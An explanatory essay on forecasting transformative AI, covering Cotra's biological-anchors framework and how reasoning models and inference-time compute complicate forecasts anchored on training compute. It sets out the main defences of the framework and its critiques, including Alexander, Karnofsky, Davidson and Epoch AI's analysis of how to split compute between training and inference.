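# Reasoning models, inference-time compute and forecasts anchored on training compute

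## What training-compute anchoring assumes, and what reasoning models changed

Training-compute anchoring is a way to forecast when AI will reach a given capability. The forecaster estimates how much computation ("compute") it would take to train a system with that capability, then estimates the year in which somebody could afford that much. Forecasters measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. Because the totals are so large, they compare them by orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, and write 1e31 for a 1 followed by 31 zeros.

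The method grew out of earlier forecasts by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. They estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second, and predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities) for the time when computers caught up. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted 2010 in 1988, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999, while Kurzweil and Legg each settled on the late 2020s around 2000. These forecasts estimated when hardware could run a brain-like program, but made little allowance for the computation needed to find that program. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that computation in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which became the best-known forecast of this kind.

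### Cotra's question and its two halves

Cotra asks when an AI project could first afford to train a "transformative model". Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Cotra described this as a tenfold speed-up in growth, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. A transformative model is a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

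She chose the narrower object because its cost can be estimated, but she told Filan that she did not think transformative AI would definitely take this form. A collection of specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, might get there sooner. Shortages of data or training environments might delay it even after the compute became affordable. An explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, says that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach, so its date could serve as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives by any route.

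The question then becomes how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and in what year a project could pay for that compute.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra extrapolated three trends to estimate when the required training compute would become affordable. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra expected the first two trends to level off eventually too.

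A rough calculation shows how the two halves of the forecast combine. A training run of 3e34 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's range, would have cost about $300,000 trillion at 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a figure Cotra uses for 2020 and calls optimistic. If the price of compute and the amount needed each halved every two and a half years until 2050, ignoring the levelling off, those 24 halvings would reduce the cost to about $18 billion, which a large company could pay. Cotra did this calculation with full probability distributions. Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounded to 2050.

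The affordability trends have already turned out too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a critic named Crox checked them against real data for 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Faster rates would fix that error, but reasoning models raise a different kind of problem, with the other half of the question and the formula behind it.

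### The formula and its central values

Most of Cotra's weight rests on what she calls the neural network anchors. They start from the computing power of the human brain and use the scaling behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate what training a model of about that size would cost. Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. For a language model that means three or four words, roughly what a person reads in a second.
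- H is the effective horizon length: how much data, in subjective seconds, the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped.
- K × P^α is the number of data points, each of them one horizon long. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), K is a constant, and Cotra's central value for the exponent α is about 0.8.

Cotra bases F on estimates of the brain's computation. In her central estimate, each synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of 1 to 10 FLOP each time, for a total of about 1e15 FLOP per second across the brain. She then multiplies this by 10, mainly because engineered designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, which gives an F of 1e16.

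She gets from F to P by assuming that a transformative model would have roughly the same ratio of compute to parameters as existing networks. Her central parameter count is therefore F divided by about 30, or 3e14. Because of this assumption, a model that uses ten times as much compute per subjective second also has ten times as many parameters. At an exponent of 0.8, it needs 6.3 times as many data points, so training it takes about 63 times as much compute.

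A 2022 paper on compute-optimal training cast some doubt on the exponent, suggesting that data needs grow in direct proportion to parameters, an exponent of 1. In a comment on nostalgebraist's link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton calculated that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than the models of the day would then need ten times as much training compute as Cotra estimated. That pushes the forecast later, for reasons unrelated to reasoning models.

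The horizon length H affects the estimate far more. Cotra explained it to Filan as what counts as one data point. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting a word, while a StarCraft-playing system may have to finish a ten-minute game to get feedback on whether it won. A student can spend an hour on a hard maths problem before checking the answer. At the far end is natural selection, where one data point is whether an animal reproduced, which takes years. If the model needs the same number of data points in each case, training compute rises in proportion to the length of each one.

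Cotra works through a small example, the cost of training a model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person does. She sets H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds, F at 1e11 and P at 3e9, somewhere between a bee and a mouse. With K at 1,700 this gives 3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 2e25 FLOP, which she prices at $200 million. (The line printed in her report has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs, but the stated total only follows from 3e9.)

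She considers three ranges of horizon length for the transformative model, along with three other anchors. Each anchor's weight is her probability that it describes the least compute needed to train the model.

| Anchor | Effective horizon length | Median training FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not used | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
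| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | not used | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, about 1e24 FLOP, and multiplies it by 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than children. Cotra then raised the median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F but sets the parameter count equal to the number of bytes in the human genome.

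Epoch AI's explainer gives different figures for some of these. It has medians of 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long one, with weights of 15% and 20% where Cotra's text has 20% and 15%. The difference in the medians is probably due to rounding. The midpoints of the three bands lie 3 OOM apart, so a medium-horizon value of 3e34 implies about 3e31 for the short horizon and 3e37 for the long one, which fall halfway between the two sets of published figures on a log scale. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, her post announcing the draft, that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". Her overall distribution for the training requirement covers about 22 OOM, so a factor of three in these medians changes little.

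### Five assumptions

Reasoning models cast doubt on five of the framework's assumptions. Cotra qualified several of them at the time, which matters for judging how far off she was.

1. One training run holds the relevant compute. The formula adds up the operations of a single run, and the affordability half asks who could pay for that run. It leaves out inference compute, which is the compute spent on running a trained model as opposed to training it. The only running costs in the total are those of running the model during its own training.

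2. Running the model costs about what running a brain does. Cotra has the transformative model working at human speed, with 0.1 to 10 passes through the network per second, at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. In her formula more compute per subjective second normally means a bigger network, hence more data. She did see a way around this: she expected researchers to try to get more computation out of each parameter, since a smaller parameter count lowers the data requirement.

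3. Long tasks multiply the cost of training. Between the middle of the short band and the middle of the long band, H grows a millionfold and takes the training bill with it. Cotra's main reason for taking long horizons seriously was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution shaped over generations lasting months or years.

4. One model suffices. This was a simplification for the sake of having something to cost. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, raises the alternative that developers might integrate many systems with different abilities to automate science, without any dedicated and astronomically expensive training run. He lists it among the reasons why the forecast might be too conservative.

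5. Other improvements act as a smooth discount on training compute. A better algorithm enters the model as a steady fall in the FLOP needed for a fixed result. Researchers express the size of a single improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. The accounting is simple as long as improvements arrive steadily and help with most tasks. It becomes awkward when a technique arrives in a jump, or helps in mathematics much more than elsewhere, or only works if the user also pays for more inference.

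Cotra qualifies the assumption about long tasks by giving reasons why the effective horizon might turn out shorter. One is that developers could train a model to carry out short steps of explicit verbal reasoning, compose those steps "over and over again" into a long chain or a search tree, and then train the model to imitate the result of the whole slow process. A decision that seems to need years of trial and error could thus become a short-horizon learning problem. Karnofsky similarly argues that a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on complete essays.

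Reasoning models work in a similar way. Cotra thought that exploiting such tactics fully would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and that they were more likely to bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She also conceded that a more accurate version of her model would shift probability toward shorter horizons over time. But she treated the idea only as a matter of training compute. A chain of a thousand short steps may take little compute to learn, but the model still has to run all thousand steps every time it makes a decision.

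### How developers make and run a 2026 system

Training starts with pretraining, a large stage in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. In a plain network, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more operations per parameter, so a common rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training. Because feedback follows every token, pretraining is at the very short end of Cotra's scale of horizons.

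Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training comes later. The model typically makes many complete attempts, called rollouts, at each task, and the training procedure makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. Developers favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as maths problems with a known answer or programming problems with a set of tests. A rollout may run to many thousands of tokens and receive only one score at the end, so this stage resembles Cotra's longer horizons much more than pretraining does. The compute it uses depends on the number and length of the rollouts.

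Neither stage would have surprised Cotra. In her 2020 sketch of how to automate customer service calls, a language model is trained on internet text, fine-tuned on call transcripts, and then improved by reinforcement learning on human ratings. But her formula uses one value of F, one average horizon and one count of data points for the whole run, rather than separate values for each stage.

In the mid-2020s, developers changed what they taught language models with reinforcement learning (RL). They began training models to use long chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Earlier language models could produce a chain of thought if a user asked for one, but it was usually short, and they seldom recovered from a mistake. When developers trained models by RL on problems with checkable answers and let them write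 at length, the models got better at splitting a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that weren't working.

Every token in the chain requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain takes more compute. Suppose a model uses 1e11 parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a direct answer of 300 tokens takes about 6e13 FLOP. If the model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is around 6e15 FLOP, a hundred times more, not counting the extra compute for attending to a longer text. The parameter count and training compute are the same in both cases. Whether such a model exceeds Cotra's figure for F is harder to say, since it depends on how many tokens of reasoning one equates with a second of human thought.

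Users can use even more compute by running parallel attempts, where the system answers the same question many times and then either takes the most common answer or has a scoring program pick the best. With 64 attempts, the example above uses about 4e17 FLOP, nearly 4 OOM more than the direct answer. Taking the most common answer only makes sense when separate attempts can give the same answer, as with a numerical problem but not an essay. Picking the best attempt requires a scorer that can recognise it.

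Developers also put models inside scaffolds, software that gives them tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A programming scaffold might let the model read a project's files, propose a change and run the tests. The software then feeds any error messages back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. One model may also delegate parts of the work to copies of itself or to cheaper models. The resulting capability depends on the whole system, so the FLOP used to train any one model measures only part of what produced it.

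The research organisation METR measures such systems by their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizon describes what a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length, H, is the amount of experience needed to produce one useful lesson in training. A system could therefore have a long time horizon even if most of its training lessons each took little experience.

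### The o1 charts and GPT-5

OpenAI made the shift public in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in a post titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. Two charts in the post showed the model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, counting one attempt per problem. Accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the compute spent while the model worked on the exam in the other.

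The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further step in accuracy required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. The plots showed that more training compute and more inference compute both helped on this exam, but OpenAI left the units off the axes. Readers therefore could not tell how many FLOP either one took, or how many OOM of extra inference compute would replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance.

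The RL chart fits Cotra's framework more easily than the inference chart does. Its compute was used for training, so one can add it to the run's total, even though her formula has no separate term for it. The inference chart shows accuracy rising after training has ended, with the parameters fixed. No term in F × H × K × P^α rises with that accuracy unless one assumes that the model now uses more compute per subjective second, and then the formula wrongly assigns it more parameters and training data too.

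The same post gave scores for parallel attempts. On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Going from 74% to 93% required no further training of o1, only more attempts and a way to choose among them. The much larger gain from 12% to 74% came from both more reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, and it is impossible to separate their effects from the scores alone. The test also consisted of mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, which are about the best case for both techniques.

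A year later the change showed up in training budgets. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, had probably taken less total training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Each earlier GPT generation had taken far more compute than the one before. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more from heavy post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI had not published the compute figures. Epoch expected the dip to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute again.

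Even a temporary dip in training compute is a problem for anyone who infers capability from it, since GPT-5 was by most measures stronger than GPT-4.5. Cotra's framework does allow for better algorithms, but it assumes they halve the compute needed for a given result only every two and a half years, or reduce it by about 13% in six months. If GPT-5 used over 13% less training compute than GPT-4.5 while also outperforming it, then either algorithms were improving much faster than she assumed, or some of the improvement came from compute that her formula does not count.

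## The view that reasoning models fit the framework

Some forecasters think reasoning models leave the essentials of Cotra's method intact. They can argue that if GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, then algorithms were improving much faster than Cotra assumed, and the remedy is to correct that rate and keep the method. Scott Alexander makes a detailed case for this in his February 2026 review of the forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

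### Effective compute and the 2024 kink

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. Alexander argues that AI has improved since then because companies built giant data centres, and that better techniques have in effect multiplied that compute. He admits he found this way of counting deeply unintuitive at first. It would have failed if developers had switched to a method so different that no amount of compute spent on the old one could match it.

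Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, predicted a paradigm change that a term for algorithmic progress could not capture. It would resemble the change in aviation between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when people could. Alexander thinks no such change had happened by early 2026.

He does find two kinks in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra's figures already reflect. Then around 2024 METR's time horizons began to lengthen faster, as developers took up test-time compute (inference compute spent on getting better answers). Alexander doesn't think this second kink did much to make the forecast wrong. Cotra wasn't measuring time horizons, and the kink is probably too small to show up against the distance she was trying to cover, which he puts at twelve orders of magnitude. That is roughly the gap between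 GPT-3 and the 3e34 FLOP of her medium-horizon anchor.

The first of these reasons is weak. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative model needs. If longer reasoning reduces that amount, her estimate is too high, whether or not she was tracking time horizons. The argument from size is more serious, but it depends on how far off the forecast was for other reasons.

### What went wrong with the growth rates

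Alexander's explanation relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox was checking the researcher Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. In 2023, Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that Epoch AI's data showed effective compute growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had forecast a factor of 3.6.

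Their forecasts of spending and of the price of compute were close to the actual figures. They ignored the length of training runs, which also affects how much compute a run uses. The large error was in the forecast for algorithms, which became 3 times as efficient each year instead of about 1.3 times.

The 3.6 may be a slip, because Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth of physical compute alone. Multiplying Cotra's own trends for the years after 2025 gives about 2.5 times a year. *Takeoff Speeds Update* reports about the same figure for the original Davidson model. It reruns that model on Epoch AI's data and appears to be Crox's report card or a version of it. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap if the forecast was 3.6, and a little over half if it was 2.5.

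Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that researchers made unusually fast progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

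Her adjustment went the wrong way, but undoing it would not have been enough. A halving every 16 months is growth of about 1.7 times a year, still far below 3. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with task difficulty. AlexNet's task was easy by frontier AI standards, and researchers had already found most of the large savings on it.

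Cotra also entered the rate as a single value. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised this two years after her report, arguing that she should have used probability distributions that changed over time for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute. Without them, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

Alexander reports that the Davidson model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and he concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. *Takeoff Speeds Update* supports that conclusion less than he suggests. The faster growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Reaching 2030 also required cutting the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP.

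That cut came from the post's central guess that late-2024 systems such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. Davidson's model has a fixed gap of 6 OOM between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so a higher estimate of current automation lowers the requirement for full automation. The post says that the 2.5% is hard to ground empirically. Because the estimate covers o1, that model's abilities, including any gained from long chains of thought, helped set the new requirement. The post does not otherwise discuss inference scaling in depth, but lists as a caveat that such scaling might make algorithmic progress much faster than 3x per year.

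The growth rates are a better yardstick for the 2024 kink than the full twelve OOM. Growth of 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 puts reality about 2.8 OOM ahead of the forecast after six years. If reasoning models were worth 1 OOM of training compute, that would be small beside twelve OOM, but more than a third of the error Alexander is trying to explain.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky defended the method on different grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, well before reasoning models existed. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. The method assumes developers will reach transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on the hardest tasks, and he thought this was almost certainly wrong. He expected narrower systems to attract money and data and gradually take on broader work, with no single "master run" at the end.

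The method also treats compute as the only major obstacle. Karnofsky contrasts this with a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's method leaves out identifiable influences that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky didn't treat its output as a best guess at the year.

He used it to decide which opinions about timelines were defensible. Under Cotra's projections, developers could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of the human brain on tasks where a single attempt takes a massive amount of computation. They would also have had 40 years to find better methods. By 2100, they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. He thought it would be surprising if none of that were enough.

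| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

On this view, reasoning models are consistent with the forecasting method. The brute-force date is a soft upper bound, and an approach that needs less compute would reach the same capabilities sooner. Karnofsky expected innovations in how developers design and train AI, and long chains of thought are one such innovation.

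The early end of his bounds has held up less well. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for people who put more than 50% on 2036, but anyone who accepts a corrected median of 2030 has to do that. His bounds used Cotra's growth rates, so they contain her error. The bounding defence is a good answer to the complaint that nobody will build AI the way Cotra costed it, but it doesn't protect the bounds from wrong inputs.

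### Inference as a one-off gain

Alexander's critics think he dismisses the 2024 kink too quickly. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that test-time compute is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 probably took less than one order of magnitude of extra training compute, while earlier generations each took about two. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than a larger training run.

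A commenter in the discussion defended Cotra. The commenter accepts that test-time compute gave AI about two years of progress almost for free, but doesn't expect that to continue, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter also argues that inference matters much less than pretraining, which has already contributed many orders of magnitude and has more to contribute.

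Suppose a person charges $1,000 for a task that a model does less reliably for $10. The user can increase inference compute 100-fold before the model costs as much as the person. If each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount of accuracy, as OpenAI's o1 charts suggested for mathematics, the user can make two tenfold increases and then has little reason to pay for a third. Most further improvement has to come from better training or cheaper compute.

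The commenter similarly argues that developers gained so much from reinforcement learning partly because they had started from almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* provides some support for this. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were saying in early 2025 that they couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same rate.

The argument about wages has gaps. The ceiling rises whenever inference gets cheaper, and there may be no such ceiling for work that no person can do at any price. The commenter also gives no cost data. Even if the gain happens only once, two years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 10.7 times a year equals about 2 OOM of effective compute, which is most of the 2.8 OOM by which the forecast had fallen behind. Unless the measured growth rate already includes part of that gain, it is hard to argue that inference gave two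 years of progress but played no major part in the forecast's failure.

### Whether anything could refute the framework

A more general objection to all these defences is that the framework may be unfalsifiable. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from whatever improvement physical compute doesn't explain, so a forecaster can attribute almost any surprise to it. If reasoning models had brought ten times the improvement, the forecaster could have accounted for it by raising the estimate of algorithmic progress. If the framework is unfalsifiable in this way, its ability to accommodate reasoning models is very little evidence in its favour.

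The compute requirement is even harder to estimate than the growth rates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares Cotra's method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses in the hope that their errors partly cancel. With five guesses, each off by a factor of two, the answer will typically be off by a factor of four or five, which is tolerable. But this only works if every guess is roughly right, and the post questions whether anyone in 2020 understood intelligence well enough to make such guesses. Alexander anticipates this objection and replies that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only the most plausible anchor barely changes her result. The post compares this to trusting an economist whose worst case is the second coming of Christ and whose best case is a gift of alien technology, because the two extremes balance.

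David Schneider-Joseph raised a related problem in a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. To judge how far the machine learning of 2020 fell short of the brain, Cotra used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these don't depend on the state of algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But the forecast needs a starting year from which the requirement falls as algorithms improve. Moving that year by 20 years changes the requirement by about 2.4 OOM if it halves every two and a half years, and by 9.5 OOM at the corrected rate of threefold improvement a year. The correction therefore makes the arbitrary choice of starting year matter about four times as much.

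The best answer to the charge of unfalsifiability is that forecasters can measure growth rates separately from the date they are trying to predict. Epoch AI's figure of 3 times a year came from data on existing models, and nobody had to choose it to get 2030. A forecaster who accepts that figure must also accept its consequences, some of which can be checked soon. In the central scenario of *Takeoff Speeds Update*, AI can automate at least 10% of AI research and development by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. If AI fell far short of those levels while effective compute kept growing as forecast, that would count against the corrected model, and raising the growth rate again would make the failure worse.

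Alexander's argument implies other ways the framework could fail. He credits Cotra with betting that progress would be smooth and measurable, so he would have to concede that the framework had failed if developers added several orders of magnitude of effective compute and gained little. He would have to concede the same if they found a technique with no compute equivalent, one that solved problems older methods could not solve at any scale. The commenter's defence can be tested more narrowly, by whether longer reasoning keeps producing large gains across many kinds of work while costing much less than human labour. Karnofsky said he would be significantly surprised to reach 2100 without transformative AI, which is a real commitment but cannot be proved wrong for decades.

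Later forecasters have kept using Cotra's effective compute. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE also used her method to set the requirement for AGI, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The original AI Futures model set its requirement using METR's time horizons instead of the brain. It estimated how much effective compute it would take to build an "automated coder", meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that this approach has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A forecaster whose predicted date passes can therefore always raise the requirement.

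## The view that inference and reinforcement learning compute must be added to the count

Writing for Epoch AI more than a year before OpenAI announced o1, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) remarked in passing in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that developers might reach human-level AI with much less training compute if they used more compute each time they ran it. This is the main idea behind another response to reasoning models, which still anchors forecasts on compute but no longer relies on a single figure for training.

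### A curve in place of a number

For a given architecture and training method, training a model usually takes a fixed multiple of the compute needed to use it once. Cotra's formula uses this fixed multiple, so each capability has a single compute requirement.

Developers have several ways to vary that ratio. They can let a smaller model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best, until it matches a model that took more compute to train. They can also train a small model on far more data than usual, which takes more compute up front but reduces the compute needed for every later use. The combinations of training compute and compute per task that give equal performance form a curve, and Cotra's estimate is one point on it. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to reduce one kind of compute by about 1 OOM while increasing the other by somewhat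 more than 1 OOM, and combinations of techniques to save up to 2 or 3 OOM.

Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 FLOP can illustrate the effect on the forecast, assuming that each OOM saved in training requires 1.5 OOM more inference compute. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the rental price of a chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP per second at $1 an hour. At that price, a model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, Cotra's central value, would cost $100 per hour of human-speed work.

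| Training FLOP | Inference FLOP per hour of human-speed work | Price of that hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3e34 | 3.6e19 | $100 |
| 3e33 | 1.1e21 | $3,200 |
| 3e32 | 3.6e22 | $100,000 |

At $100 an hour, the system costs about as much as a well-paid professional, so whoever could afford to train it could probably find a use for it. The system in the last row needs a hundredth of the training compute, which brings the training run forward by about five years at Cotra's growth rates, or about two at the faster rates Epoch AI measured. But an hour of its work costs $100,000, which hardly anybody would pay.

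The forecaster therefore also has to test whether running the model is affordable. A transformative model has to run in many copies, so the relevant year is the first in which a model at some point on the curve is affordable both to train and to run at scale. If it takes a lot of inference compute to replace a little training compute, that point may lie close to Cotra's original one.

AI research might be an exception. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that AI companies could use expensive versions of their own models internally to speed up their research. A company might pay a lot for work that nobody else can buy, especially if the work leads to algorithms that make the next system cheaper. In that case, the expensive versions would matter long before they made sense for ordinary jobs.

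### Davidson's runtime term

Davidson's takeoff model includes a version of this exchange. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements, but his median date is ten years earlier than hers. His summary attributes the difference to the combined effect of three changes. He modelled the feedback loop from AI to AI research, allowed more spending on the largest training run, and included the possibility that developers could use enormous amounts of runtime compute (his name for inference compute) to reach full automation sooner.

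The model separates two milestones. AI can "perform" a task once developers have trained a capable enough system, and it can "automate" the task once there are also enough chips to run copies in place of all the people who do it. A system that falls short of the training requirement can't do the task, no matter how many chips are available, unless the model allows extra runtime compute to make up for some of the missing training.

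The results of Davidson's model depend heavily on how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer objected that Davidson had this substitution switched off. The reviewer thought developers would certainly make this trade in practice, and that the outputs were too sensitive to it to leave it out. Davidson had written that experiments supported the substitution over at least a few orders of magnitude, while a theoretical argument seemed to support it almost without limit. The reviewer's own theoretical analysis put the limit at about three orders of magnitude.

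Davidson seems to have let runtime compute substitute for training compute in the published results, since he lists this among the reasons for his earlier date. The dates in the model's Monte Carlo analysis also suggest this. At the 80th percentile, full automation comes in 2070.3 and AGI in 2070.6. Full automation requires a capable system plus enough copies of it, so it's hard to see how it could come before AGI without that substitution.

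At the median, AGI arrives in 2043.2 and full automation about a month later, in 2043.3. Running costs add little delay because Davidson takes the brain's computation as 1e15 FLOP per second, without Cotra's extra factor of ten, and that much computation costs only about $10 an hour. He therefore expected that once AI could do a task, it would do it more cheaply than a person. In a footnote, he allowed that the first systems able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, with the price falling later, and reasoning models make that possibility much more important.

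Epoch AI's later model of AI and economic growth, *GATE* (2025), similarly tracks training and inference compute together. When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it cited reasoning models as the precedent for letting extra inference compute automate more tasks.

### Why a developer would spend about equally on both

The curve doesn't determine which combination a developer will choose. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* answers this by finding the combination that uses the least total compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (1e21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference across all its users, and can cut inference compute tenfold by increasing training compute tenfold, with no loss of quality. Making this trade once lowers the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 10 + 10 = 20. Making it again would bring the total back to 101, so the developer minimizes total compute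 by using equal amounts for training and inference.

The split that minimizes total compute changes if training and inference don't trade off one OOM for one OOM. Suppose 1 OOM of training replaces 2 OOM of inference, and the developer has divided 300 zettaFLOP equally between them. Raising training by 0.1 OOM, from 150 to about 189, lets the developer cut inference by 0.2 OOM, from 150 to about 95. The total drops to about 283 with no loss of performance. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to about 315, and a step in the other direction also raises it.

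If β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when β × training = α × inference, because a small swap at that point adds as much compute to one budget as it removes from the other. Training's share of the total is then α/(α + β). The two budgets differ by a factor of ten only if α and β do too, and Epoch AI considers a ratio that extreme far outside what the evidence supports.

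A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI used similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. At the time, developers trained models on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence because the calculation ignores differences between the models OpenAI was running.

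If this argument is right, adding inference to the count changes very little. Doubling the total adds 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is negligible in a forecast whose training requirement spans 22. The exchange between training and inference compute matters much more, because it determines how much training compute a capability needs.

It also means that the best-known model may be a poor guide to what its developer can do. A company with a billion users has good reason to spend more on training if that makes each answer cheaper to produce. Someone who only wants to solve a few hard problems is better off training less and spending more on each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson expected widely deployed models to be relatively cheap to run, with much more capable versions available to only a few.

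The equal split depends on developers still having ways to trade one kind of compute for the other. Once they have used every technique for reducing inference compute, inference could permanently take up most of the compute budget. Epoch AI also assumes that developers know in advance how much demand there will be, which they don't.

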